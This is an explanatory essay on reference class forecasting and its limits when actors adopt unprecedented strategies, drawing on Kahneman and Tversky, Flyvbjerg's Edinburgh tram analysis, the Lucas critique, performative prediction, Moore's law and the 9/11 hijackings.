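# Reference class forecasting when actors try strategies with no precedent

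## What is reference class forecasting, and what does it assume?

Reference class forecasting is a method of predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster collects past cases that resemble the one in question (the reference class), counts how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and uses that frequency as the forecast or as a starting point for it. Life insurers set premiums this way, and someone who expects a builder to finish late because builders usually do reasons the same way. The British government uses a formal version to budget roads and railways, and people who forecast wars or elections use a looser one.

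### The inside view and the outside view

The idea comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished information about the case being forecast from information about the class of similar cases. In a sales forecast for a new novel, for example, the first kind includes the author and plot, and the second includes the sales figures of other novels. People rely heavily on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty and unreliable, and neglect the figures for the class even when they have them.

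In planning, this habit produces overly optimistic forecasts, an error Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if no delivery arrives late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten possible mishaps each have an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but a planner who considers them one by one sees each as unlikely. Asking how long such buildings usually take avoids this error, because the answer already includes delays from mishaps nobody thought to list.

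In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on decision making. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, after a year's work the members privately estimated that the rest would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the others, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years. Kahneman rightly calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke, since one expert's memory is poor data, but it was still much closer than the team's estimates.

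Forecasting from the details of the case is now called the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied this distinction to organisations in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), arguing that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and so anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

The outside view need not displace everything else the forecaster knows. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure starts from the class average and moves toward the forecaster's impression of the case only as far as such impressions have proved reliable:

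forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Here r is the correlation between impressions and outcomes. Suppose novels of some type sell 5,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a manuscript to sell 20,000. If editors' hunches correlate with sales at 0.3, the forecast is 5,000 + 0.3 × 15,000 = 9,500 copies. If r were zero, the forecast would be the average, 5,000.

### Flyvbjerg's procedure

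Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for public budgets. In the three steps he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class and places the new project in it.

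Suppose planners expect a motorway to cost £100 million. Flyvbjerg's reference class, compiled for the UK Department for Transport, contains 172 completed road schemes. After adjusting for inflation, half of them overran their budgets by 15% or less, and four in five overran by 32% or less. Without examining what might go wrong with this particular motorway, the forecaster concludes that a budget of £115 million has a 50% chance of being enough and £132 million has an 80% chance. A 90% chance requires £145 million. A ministry with many projects can accept a lower chance because savings on one can cover losses on another, but a town building a single tramway needs a higher one.

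Kahneman and Tversky disagree with Flyvbjerg about how much adjusting to allow in the last step. Kahneman and Tversky's formula makes room for judgement of the particular case. Flyvbjerg distrusts that judgement because it can bring back the planners' optimism, and he accepts an adjustment only on hard evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, he told the inquiry that he had never come across a project where the adjustment turned out to be justified.

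The Edinburgh trams were also the first project on which planners used the method. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup reviewed the proposed Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. It took the promoters' base cost of £255 million and added the uplifts for rail, which are higher than those for roads: 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. The resulting estimates were £357 million and £400 million, compared with the promoters' estimate of about £320 million.

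Those numbers can't be compared directly with an outcome, because the city later built a different route. In 2007 the final business case estimated that line 1a, from the airport to Newhaven, would cost £498 million. This included a 15% allowance for risk, which the planners thought had a 90% chance of being enough. A shortened line opened in May 2014, nearly three years late. Its reported cost was £776.7 million, but the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2023) put the best estimate at £835.7 million.

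Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, calculated an overrun of 52% after inflation. That falls between the 40% and 57% marks of the rail class, so the overrun was ordinary for a rail project. The planners had put the chance of an overrun above 15% at one in ten. Flyvbjerg helped write the British guidance, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and a single result cannot validate a probability. The 52% also probably understates the overrun, since it predates the inquiry's higher cost estimate and the city got less track than it had planned. Even so, the rail class was a far better guide than the planners' own analysis.

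### Do base rates improve forecasts?

The best evidence from outside construction comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. They gave a random subset of the volunteers less than an hour of training on topics that included comparison classes and base rates. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% and helped in all four years.

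Those percentages are based on the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. On the tournament's scale, someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32. Cutting that score by a tenth is roughly like going from there to saying 83% and being right 83% of the time. That is a modest improvement, but a good one for an hour's reading.

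The trial tested the whole module, so it can't show how much base rates contributed. The project also asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had applied, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. Kokotajlo points out that questions with a good reference class may be easier. The tournament questions also mostly concerned geopolitics less than a year ahead. Tetlock's advice from the tournament is to begin with the outside view and then adjust cautiously for the case.

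A later experiment tried the same advice on language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024, using a bare request for a probability and 37 modified prompts. One prompt told the model to consider first how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the particulars. It improved the Brier score by 0.011, where the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 (on a scale half the size of the tournament's). That gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, but it was significant in a simpler test without those allowances. A second study added two reasoning models and combined the base-rate prompt with an instruction to reason step by step, and the gain disappeared.

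This is weak support at best. The models may already have drawn on base rates without being told to, and some of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, have a base rate near one half, so there is little to gain from using it. Nearly all the questions in both the tournament and the experiment were about a world expected to carry on much as before.

### Exchangeability

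That expectation is called exchangeability, a concept the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made central to probability theory in the 1930s. Cases are exchangeable when reordering them would not change any probability the forecaster assigns. They need not be independent. Learning that twenty railways overran should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the twenty-first will too, which is why past cases are useful for forecasting new ones. But if the cases are exchangeable, the forecaster has no reason to treat the twenty-first differently because it comes last.

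Some results follow from exchangeability alone. The Department for Transport's rail class held 46 projects. If a new project is exchangeable with them, each of the 47 is equally likely to have the worst overrun, so the chance that the new one sets a record is 1 in 47, or about 2% (ignoring ties). The class gives no estimate of how large that record overrun would be.

For construction costs the assumption looks fairly safe. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years of data, which suggests that an old project is about as good a guide as a recent one. But Flyvbjerg and Budzier note that a larger and newer set of rail projects has more very large overruns than the 2004 figures imply.

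Exchangeability fails outright when there is a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a new average level or growth rate. If railway builders everywhere adopted a technique that halved overruns, the 46 old projects would overstate the overruns to expect on new ones. Statistical tests can detect such a break, but mostly once enough data has accumulated after it.

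### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and different classes give different forecasts. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher forecasting a book's sales could compare it with all hardcover novels, with books on the same topic, or with the author's earlier books. The widest class has the most data, but its members resemble the new book least. The author's earlier books resemble it most, but there may be only three of them, and the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range.

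The planners of Edinburgh's tram chose the reference class that let the project go ahead. An early version of the business case labelled the tram "standard civil engineering", a category that consisted of three road projects in the Treasury's source data and called for a 44% uplift. The other available category called for 66%, which would have exceeded the funds on offer. The risk manager told the inquiry that an allowance of that size "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

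Data can settle part of a dispute over which reference class to use. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had figures for 63 light rail schemes, but they advise against using those alone to forecast a tram's overrun. Light rail overruns are statistically similar to those of other railways, so the narrower class would discard information with no benefit. However, a test of this kind can only compare classes that somebody has already proposed, on outcomes already recorded.

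Frequentism defines an event's probability as its frequency in some class, so an event has as many probabilities as it has classes. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the same problem arises for rival theories, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or a rational degree of belief. The theories that escape it do so by putting almost no constraint on what a probability should be. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A 50% overrun has one probability given that the project is a railway and another given that it is a railway run by a company that has never built one. Neither is its unconditional probability. A forecaster who accepts this can still compare classes by how well they have predicted, but has to state the class along with the number. Disputes over estimates of AI catastrophe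 are largely about which class to use.

### Actions with no precedent

An unprecedented strategy is one that an actor could choose but that appears nowhere in the data used for the forecast. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is hard to find when a project involves unfamiliar technology.

A familiar action taken to a new degree is a milder problem than an entirely new action. Suppose a tram company spends three times as much on ground surveys as any company in the class. No past case matches, but past companies spent varying amounts, so the forecaster can look at how overruns changed with spending and cautiously extrapolate. If no company in the class took the action in any amount, the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

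Claims of novelty need checking because people make them easily. Flyvbjerg calls the habit of seeing one's own project as a one-off "uniqueness bias." Edinburgh's tram company, tie, relied on an untested arrangement of contracts that would pass the risk of design changes to the builder, and so expected its allowance for optimism to fall to about zero once it signed. The specific arrangement was new, but trying to manage risk through procurement had plenty of precedent, and the guidance tie was using attributed only about 2% of the usual optimism to procurement. The company signed before it had finished the design or moved the pipes and cables, so it never carried out the strategy. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's rule is to treat a first-time innovation as an added risk until it has been shown to work.

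An unprecedented strategy is also different from a structural break. One company's odd contract, even a successful one, adds a single unusual case to an otherwise unchanged class. A structural break occurs when the new action keeps working and the first mover repeats it, or when rivals copy it or change their own behaviour in response.

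## Why can a change of strategy undo a statistical pattern?

A statistical pattern in human affairs usually reflects how people responded to the circumstances of the time. When one actor changes those circumstances, others may respond differently, and a pattern that held for decades can disappear. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) recounts an example that the economist Thomas Sargent took from football. If a league changed the offside rule, players would stand in different places, and figures from earlier seasons would no longer show where to expect them, however many matches those figures covered.

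Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. He wrote about governments, but his reasoning applies to any actor whose moves other people take into account.

### Lucas's argument

By the 1970s economists were advising governments with large statistical models. From past data they estimated how spending, investment and wages responded to one another and to policy. Then they entered alternative policies and compared the results. In symbols:

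next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for the numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. The comparison makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the parameters of an economic model, θ, generally change when policy changes. These parameters summarise people's decision rules. How much a household spends depends on the income it expects, and how much a firm invests depends on the taxes it expects. Those expectations depend on how the government has been behaving, so a new policy gives people reason to adopt new rules, and θ changes with them. An economist who simulates the new policy with the old θ is therefore assuming that people will keep following their old rules. Better data would not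 solve this problem, because it arises even if the old θ was exactly right.

One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the cost of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on raises the stock of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the Hall and Jorgenson method implies. If governments offer the credit often but always briefly, the ratio is about 7. Both figures are rough because he assumed firms could adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to lower them.

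### The Phillips curve, year by year

Lucas's most famous criticism was of the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. It is named after A. W. Phillips, who charted nearly a century of British wages and unemployment in 1958. Many economists took it to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Suppose the true relation, in percentage points, is:

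inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment)

Suppose also that inflation has long fluctuated around 2% without any trend, so people expect 2% every year whatever happened the year before. An economist who plots the data will find that inflation = 5 − 0.5 × unemployment. The equation may fit the data very well, and it seems to imply that the government could have 4% unemployment if it accepted only 3% inflation.

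The government accepts the trade-off and holds unemployment at 4%. Inflation then stays above 2%, so anyone who signs a wage contract expecting 2% loses money. People start to expect last year's rate instead.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Old curve's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
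| 4 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

The old curve holds in the first year, which might encourage the government to continue. After that, each rise in expected inflation lifts actual inflation by another point. Going back to 6% unemployment would only stop inflation from rising further, leaving it at 7%. To bring inflation back to 2%, the government would have to hold unemployment at 8% for five years, which would cancel out the entire earlier reduction in unemployment.

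How fast this happens depends on how people form their expectations. If they also project last year's increase forward, inflation in the first four years is 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%. If they understand the policy completely, expected inflation equals actual inflation, and the equation holds only at 6% unemployment, so the government cannot reach 4% unemployment at any rate of inflation.

Lucas's own model comes to the same conclusion, and it explains why the curve existed in the first place. Each seller sees the price of one good and cannot tell whether demand for that good has risen or all prices have. Sellers produce more in proportion to the part of a price rise that they attribute to their own good, which is:

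variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the general price level and the relative price of a seller's good have equal variance, sellers attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own good. If government policy makes the variance of the general price level four times as large, they attribute only a fifth to it, and the same surprise has a much smaller effect on output. The relation between price surprises and output therefore weakens as a government tries harder to exploit it.

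### The 1970s

American data at first resembled the table. According to Labor Department figures, unemployment stayed below 4% from 1966 to 1969, and consumer price inflation rose every year, from 1.6% in 1965 to 5.5% in 1969. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that a lasting rise in inflation would not lower average unemployment. Inflation then peaked at 12% in December 1974 and at more than 14% in March 1980, while unemployment reached 9% in 1975. Such high inflation and unemployment together did not fit the old curve. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that the curve had fitted well until the end of the 1960s and then seemed to vanish from the data.

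The Keynesian economists whose models Lucas attacked offered an explanation other than changed expectations. They argued that the parameters had stayed stable and that the models lacked supply shocks, such as the jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974. Goutsmedt and colleagues also quote Franco Modigliani, a leading Keynesian, who agreed that policy can change the structure of the economy and objected only to how Lucas's followers applied the idea.

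The two explanations are compatible, because the oil shock can explain why inflation jumped and expectations can explain why it did not come back down. In the equation above, with unemployment kept at 6%, a one-year oil shock of 4 points raises inflation to 6%. Inflation returns to 2% the next year if people always expect 2%, but stays at 6% if they expect last year's rate. The history of the 1970s is therefore good evidence against the old curve, but it cannot show how much of the curve's failure came from people responding to policy.

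### The remedy and its limits

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that don't change with policy, mainly people's preferences and the technology available to them. In his model of sellers, how readily they shift work from tomorrow to today should stay roughly constant, while the share of a price rise that they attribute to their own good should change with policy. An economist who separates the two can work out how θ varies with the government's policy rule, and so compare different rules.

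Quantities that policy does not change are hard to find. Many later models assume that firms reset their prices with a fixed probability each month or quarter. This simplifies the mathematics, but a firm facing 15% inflation has good reason to change its prices more often than one facing 2%. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics constantly attack this assumption on Lucas's own grounds.

The more serious limit is that people have to know the new rule. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond only when the two groups share a view of what is coming. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of the change slowly and unevenly, and he thought their response would be unpredictable. He also doubted that economists could assess the tax credit the United States introduced in 1962, because they would have to infer what rule firms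 thought lay behind it, and the policy's novelty made this difficult or perhaps impossible.

That concession matters for an unprecedented strategy because nobody has a rule for it yet. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect the old pattern to fail but doesn't show what will replace it. The blog post *The Lucas Critique* describes a related weakness. In these models, people know everything about their situation except that it is about to change, even though the economist writing the model knows that it could.

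### Hendry's reply

David Hendry (2000) agrees in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* that economic models break down from time to time, but he denies that Lucas explained why.

In Hendry's account, forecasts fail mainly because of unanticipated level shifts, which are lasting changes in the average around which a series moves. Suppose households spend 90% of their income on average, and each year they close a third of any gap between their spending and that level. If they start closing half the gap, forecasts will be too high in some years and too low in others, and the errors will roughly cancel. But if the average falls from 90% to 85%, every forecast will be too high until somebody corrects the model. Lucas's argument is about how strongly people react, which here means how fast they close the gap. Hendry's error formulas and simulations, described later,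 indicate that changes in that speed do little systematic harm to forecasts and are hard to detect. A run of bad forecasts is therefore weak evidence that people have changed their decision rules.

Hendry also disputes Lucas's account of how people form expectations. Lucas's examples use rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. In a world with unforeseen level shifts, forming such beliefs would require people to know every relevant fact and how it affects the outcome at each moment, including the effects of events nobody foresaw. Hendry thinks sensible people will instead use a robust forecasting device, a simple rule that recovers quickly after a break, such as expecting next year's growth to equal this year's. When policy changes, the rule stays the same even though its forecasts change. If people's behaviour depends on such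 forecasts, a model that includes the forecasts can keep the same θ when policy changes.

The Phillips curve example partly bears him out. People who expect last year's inflation are using a robust rule, and putting it into the equation gives:

inflation = last year's inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment)

This version holds at 4%, 6% or 8% unemployment, so a government could safely use it to compare policies. Only the relation that left expectations out failed. But in the example people adopted the rule only because the policy had changed. Before that, expecting 2% was the better guess. Hendry allows for such "gear changes", in which a series starts to drift and people switch to a different kind of rule. He also concedes that a change in reactions may cause a level shift. In the example, the old curve's slope stayed at 0.5, but its level rose by a point a year because people had changed how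 they formed expectations. So Hendry's distinction between level shifts and changed decision rules is a good guide to which errors to expect, although a changed rule can cause a level shift.

His last argument is that a model can forecast badly and still be useful for policy. A model of consumer spending will forecast badly if a war breaks out, but it may still be right about how households respond to a sales tax. In the 1970s, for example, Hendry and his colleagues added an adjustment for changes in purchase tax to their model of British consumer spending. That adjustment, first made to handle an exception, later predicted the effects of introducing value added tax and of roughly doubling it in 1979.

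A rule can also forecast accurately without predicting the effect of a new policy. In the table above, a forecaster who knew no economics and added last year's increase to last year's inflation would have been exactly right from year 2 onwards, but could not have told the government what 5% unemployment would do. Hendry suggests using a statistical rule for the forecast and adding an economic model's prediction of the response to a new policy.

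Lucas also separated forecasting from policy advice. He thought the models of his day forecast well over a few quarters, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them, but he denied that this was evidence of their value for policy. Hendry accepts the separation and concludes that bad forecasts do not discredit a model's policy advice. Both inferences are sound, so a model's forecasting record is weak evidence about what happens when somebody acts differently.

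Hendry himself points out the weakest part of his argument. If changes in people's reactions are hard to detect, an economist may fit a single model across two regimes and get a mixture that describes neither. The model may then be wrong even about the direction of a policy's effect. Hendry answers that most policy changes also shift averages, so economists will soon discover the mistake, but he admits that this is little consolation to anyone who has already acted on the advice.

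### What the tests found

For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that people mostly do not change their rules when policy changes. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) gathered every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique and numerous studies that went against it.

Most of those studies used a version of the same test. The economist looks for a date when the policy rule changed, then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed too. Carlo Favero and Hendry had applied it to the demand for money in Britain. How much money people want to hold depends on the inflation they expect, so a change in how the authorities supply money ought to alter the equation for demand. They found a change in how money was supplied but none in the equation for demand.

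That result has other possible interpretations. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, showed that in some models with rational expectations, more than one outcome is consistent with what everyone believes. In such models, the equation for behaviour need not change when the policy rule does, so the demand for money could stay stable even though people's expectations were rational.

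The more damaging objection is that the test misses real changes. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried it on a simulated economy and concluded that it cannot detect the effect in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated an economy whose central bank turns much tougher on inflation, as the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. They ran 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it. Any effect on other equations came from the policy change alone.

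The usual test detected a break in the inflation equation 9% of the time and in the output equation 3% of the time, close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the change, but the tougher policy also made them much smaller. Allowing for this raised detection to 45% for inflation and 17% for output. Lubik and Surico applied the corrected method to actual US data from 1960 to 2005 and found breaks in the interest rate equation in 1980, the inflation equation in 1981 and the output equation in 1983. The usual test missed the breaks in inflation and output.

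These results greatly weaken the earlier reviews, because a test that rarely detects a real effect provides little evidence when it finds none. They do not prove Lucas right about the 1980s, since the simulated detection rates depend on one model and the breaks in the actual data could have had other causes. Some economists attribute the calmer economy after 1982 mostly to smaller shocks.

Lucas was right that a pattern that depends on people's expectations may not hold once those expectations change. But he overstated the point by writing that "any" change in policy alters the structure of a model. People can ignore a change that is small or doesn't affect them, and some rules of thumb work under many policies. Hendry is right that most failed forecasts have more ordinary causes, but wrong to call the critique irrelevant, because the evidence for that came largely from tests that could not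 have detected the problem Lucas described. A forecaster should ask what the people behind a pattern were responding to, and whether the new move changes it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Like a government, a published forecast can directly change people's expectations, and their response may make the forecast false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether a public prediction can be correct when people react to it.

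Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of next season's wheat price. The higher the forecast, the more wheat farmers plant, and the lower the actual price. Say the actual price in pounds per tonne will be 300 − 0.5 × forecast. If the ministry announces £240, the price will be £180, but if it announces £200, the price will be £200. A correct public forecast is one that comes true after everybody has reacted to it, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

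Grunberg and Modigliani showed that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. The outcome must lie within known limits and change continuously with the forecast. For one quantity, the proof is simple. The outcome cannot be below a forecast set at the lower limit or above one set at the upper limit, so as the forecast moves smoothly between the limits, it must equal the outcome somewhere. For several quantities, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

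The result holds only if the ministry knows how farmers will react to its forecast, which it doesn't if their reaction has no precedent. A jump in how farmers react as the forecast changes can also make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose farmers abandon wheat whenever the forecast is below £200, which sends the price to £250, and otherwise plant so much that it falls to £150. Then no announced price comes true. In other situations, several different forecasts would each come true if announced. A confident public forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a confident forecast that it will survive keeps depositors calm.

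Forecasters rarely know in advance how people will react to a forecast, so they publish it, see what happens and revise. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcomes it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

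In place of a single number, they consider a predictive model with parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to that model. The model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises average loss on data from D(θ_stable)

A stable model can still have higher loss in use than a very different model that leads people to behave more predictably. Its predictions also need not be good for anyone. The bank's model can be stable and accurate while causing some of the defaults it predicts.

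Retraining converges to a single stable model if people's responses are weak enough compared with the shape of the loss function. The condition is:

ε < γ / β

The number ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one (its strong convexity), and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change (its smoothness). When ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never converge.

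For the wheat forecast, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that a £1 change in the forecast moves the price by less than £1. In the first example it moves the price by 50p. If the ministry starts at £240 and always announces the last price it saw, its forecasts are £240, £180, £210 and £195, and they continue to approach £200. If farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 450 − 1.25 × forecast, the correct forecast is still £200. But a ministry that starts at £220 then announces £175, about £231 and about £161, and each correction makes the next error larger.

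The theorem also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, meaning that people always respond to the same model in the same way. If they invent a new way to respond, the ministry's target changes, and its earlier progress toward the old target is of little use.

### Moore's law

A forecast can also come true because people aim for it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. The industry then adopted the trend, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Firms, investors and governments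 could then plan around the same dates.

Coordination matters in the chip industry because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs at the same time. A supplier whose part is ready two years early earns nothing from being early, and one that is two years late loses its customers. Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

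The regular doublings of Moore's law came from a strategy that chip companies shared. Physics and budgets limited the pace, so a prediction that transistor counts would double every month would have failed no matter how many firms believed it. But a somewhat slower schedule than the actual one might also have come true, with every firm pacing its investment to match. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that firms will keep following the shared strategy, so the trend's smoothness is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped.

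Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level) may work similarly. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can bring the predicted systems sooner, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment. A forecast of rapid progress may also provoke regulation that slows it, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

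## When has one actor's new move broken a reliable pattern?

Moore's law lasted because chip companies kept to a shared plan. Three of the patterns below also depended on how people behaved, and each failed when somebody behaved differently. Hijackers had wanted to live, insiders had chosen presidential candidates, and banks had kept few reserves. In the last case, by contrast, many investors in the late 1990s believed that a new economy had made the old measures of share prices obsolete, and they were mostly wrong.

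### Aircraft hijacking

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, hijackers seized dozens of American airliners, often to reach Cuba or to bargain for money. Airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* recounts how the economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed. Someone who looked only at hijackings would have predicted less terrorism.

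Two other economists asked what the attackers did instead. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, took quarterly data on each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 and estimated the effects of six policies. Their method predicts each type from recent numbers of all the types, plus a term that switches on when a policy begins. For a single type of attack it looks like this:

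attacks this quarter = a + b × attacks last quarter + c × policy + chance

"Policy" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. A permanent policy eventually changes the average by c ÷ (1 − b). If b is 0.5 and c is 2, there are two extra attacks in the first quarter, and the average eventually rises by four.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Enders compares terrorist groups to firms with scarce resources, which switch to a similar product when one becomes more expensive. The government made the new move, and the attackers responded with methods they already knew. So the old base rates were too high for hijackings and too low for kidnappings.

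The size of the shift from hijackings to other attacks is uncertain. The method attributes to the detectors any lasting change that began when they were introduced, but the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers. A review from Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings but describes the shift to other attacks only as a possibility.

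Hijackers who still got aboard typically wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer they held a plane, the more likely the incident was to end peacefully. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, American officials drew on this record when they wrote guidance for flight crews in the early 1980s. They told crews not to try to overpower hijackers, to land as soon as possible and to play for time. They assumed, among other things, that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

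On 11 September 2001, four teams of al-Qaeda hijackers at first acted like earlier hijackers. They took over the planes by force, and on three of the flights they threatened passengers with a bomb. They also made announcements implying that the plane was heading for an airport. The 9/11 Commission found that crews had no reason at that point to depart from their training. Unlike earlier hijackers, each team included a trained pilot who meant to crash the plane into a building.

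Three of the planes hit their targets. On one of them, United Flight 175, a passenger guessed by phone that the hijackers intended to fly into a building, and another said that people were considering storming the cockpit, but they had very little time. Hijackers seized United Flight 93 later, at 9:28, after planes had hit both towers of the World Trade Center. Ten passengers and at least two crew members learned of those crashes through phone calls, according to the Deseret News' *9/11 report details the struggle on Flight 93*. They attacked the hijackers at 9:57. HeraldNet's *Passengers never got into cockpit on Flight 93* reports the Commission's conclusion that they did not reach the controls, but the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field instead of hitting its target in Washington.

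The new strategy worked only while its victims expected an ordinary hijacking. That expectation lasted 71 minutes after the first plane struck at 8:46, and on Flight 93 it lasted 29 minutes after the takeover. Airlines then strengthened cockpit doors, and nobody repeated the attack on an American airliner in the following two decades.

A poorly chosen reference class explains the failure better than chance or a thin record. All four crashes came from one plan, so chance does not explain them. The record covered hundreds of hijackings worldwide, although most were old, and AVweb's *Operational Mayhem* notes that nobody had hijacked an American aircraft for 15 years. Al-Qaeda had attacked two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer *Cole* in 2000, all with suicide bombers. A forecaster who asked how al-Qaeda attacks, rather than how hijackers behave, would have put a much higher probability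 on suicide. But this class was small and would not have suggested the scale of the attack. The 9/11 Commission counts fewer than 50 Americans killed by al-Qaeda and its affiliates before that day.

Officials had also considered suicide hijacking. *Foresight — and Hindsight* quotes the Commission's account of an August 1999 paper by Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysts. The analysts listed suicide hijacking among al-Qaeda's possible operations but judged it an unlikely last resort, because dead hijackers could not bargain for prisoners. In spring 2001, according to press coverage quoted by the blog This Modern World, the FAA told airports that a hijacker who wanted a spectacular suicide would probably prefer a domestic flight. An FAA spokesperson later said that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers, which these documents contradict. The 1999 analysts gave the scenario a low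 probability because they assumed that the hijackers would have the same goals as earlier ones.

### The 2016 Republican nomination

Since 1972, American parties have chosen presidential candidates mainly through votes in each state. In *The Party Decides* (2008), the political scientists Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller argued that insiders (politicians, allied interest groups and activists) still usually settle the nomination before anyone votes. They measured the insiders' preference by counting public endorsements in the year before the first contest, the Iowa caucuses, giving more weight to more important endorsers. *Political Parties in Rough Weather* (Cohen, Karol et al., 2008) reported that the insiders' favourite won all nine contested nominations from 1980 to 2000.

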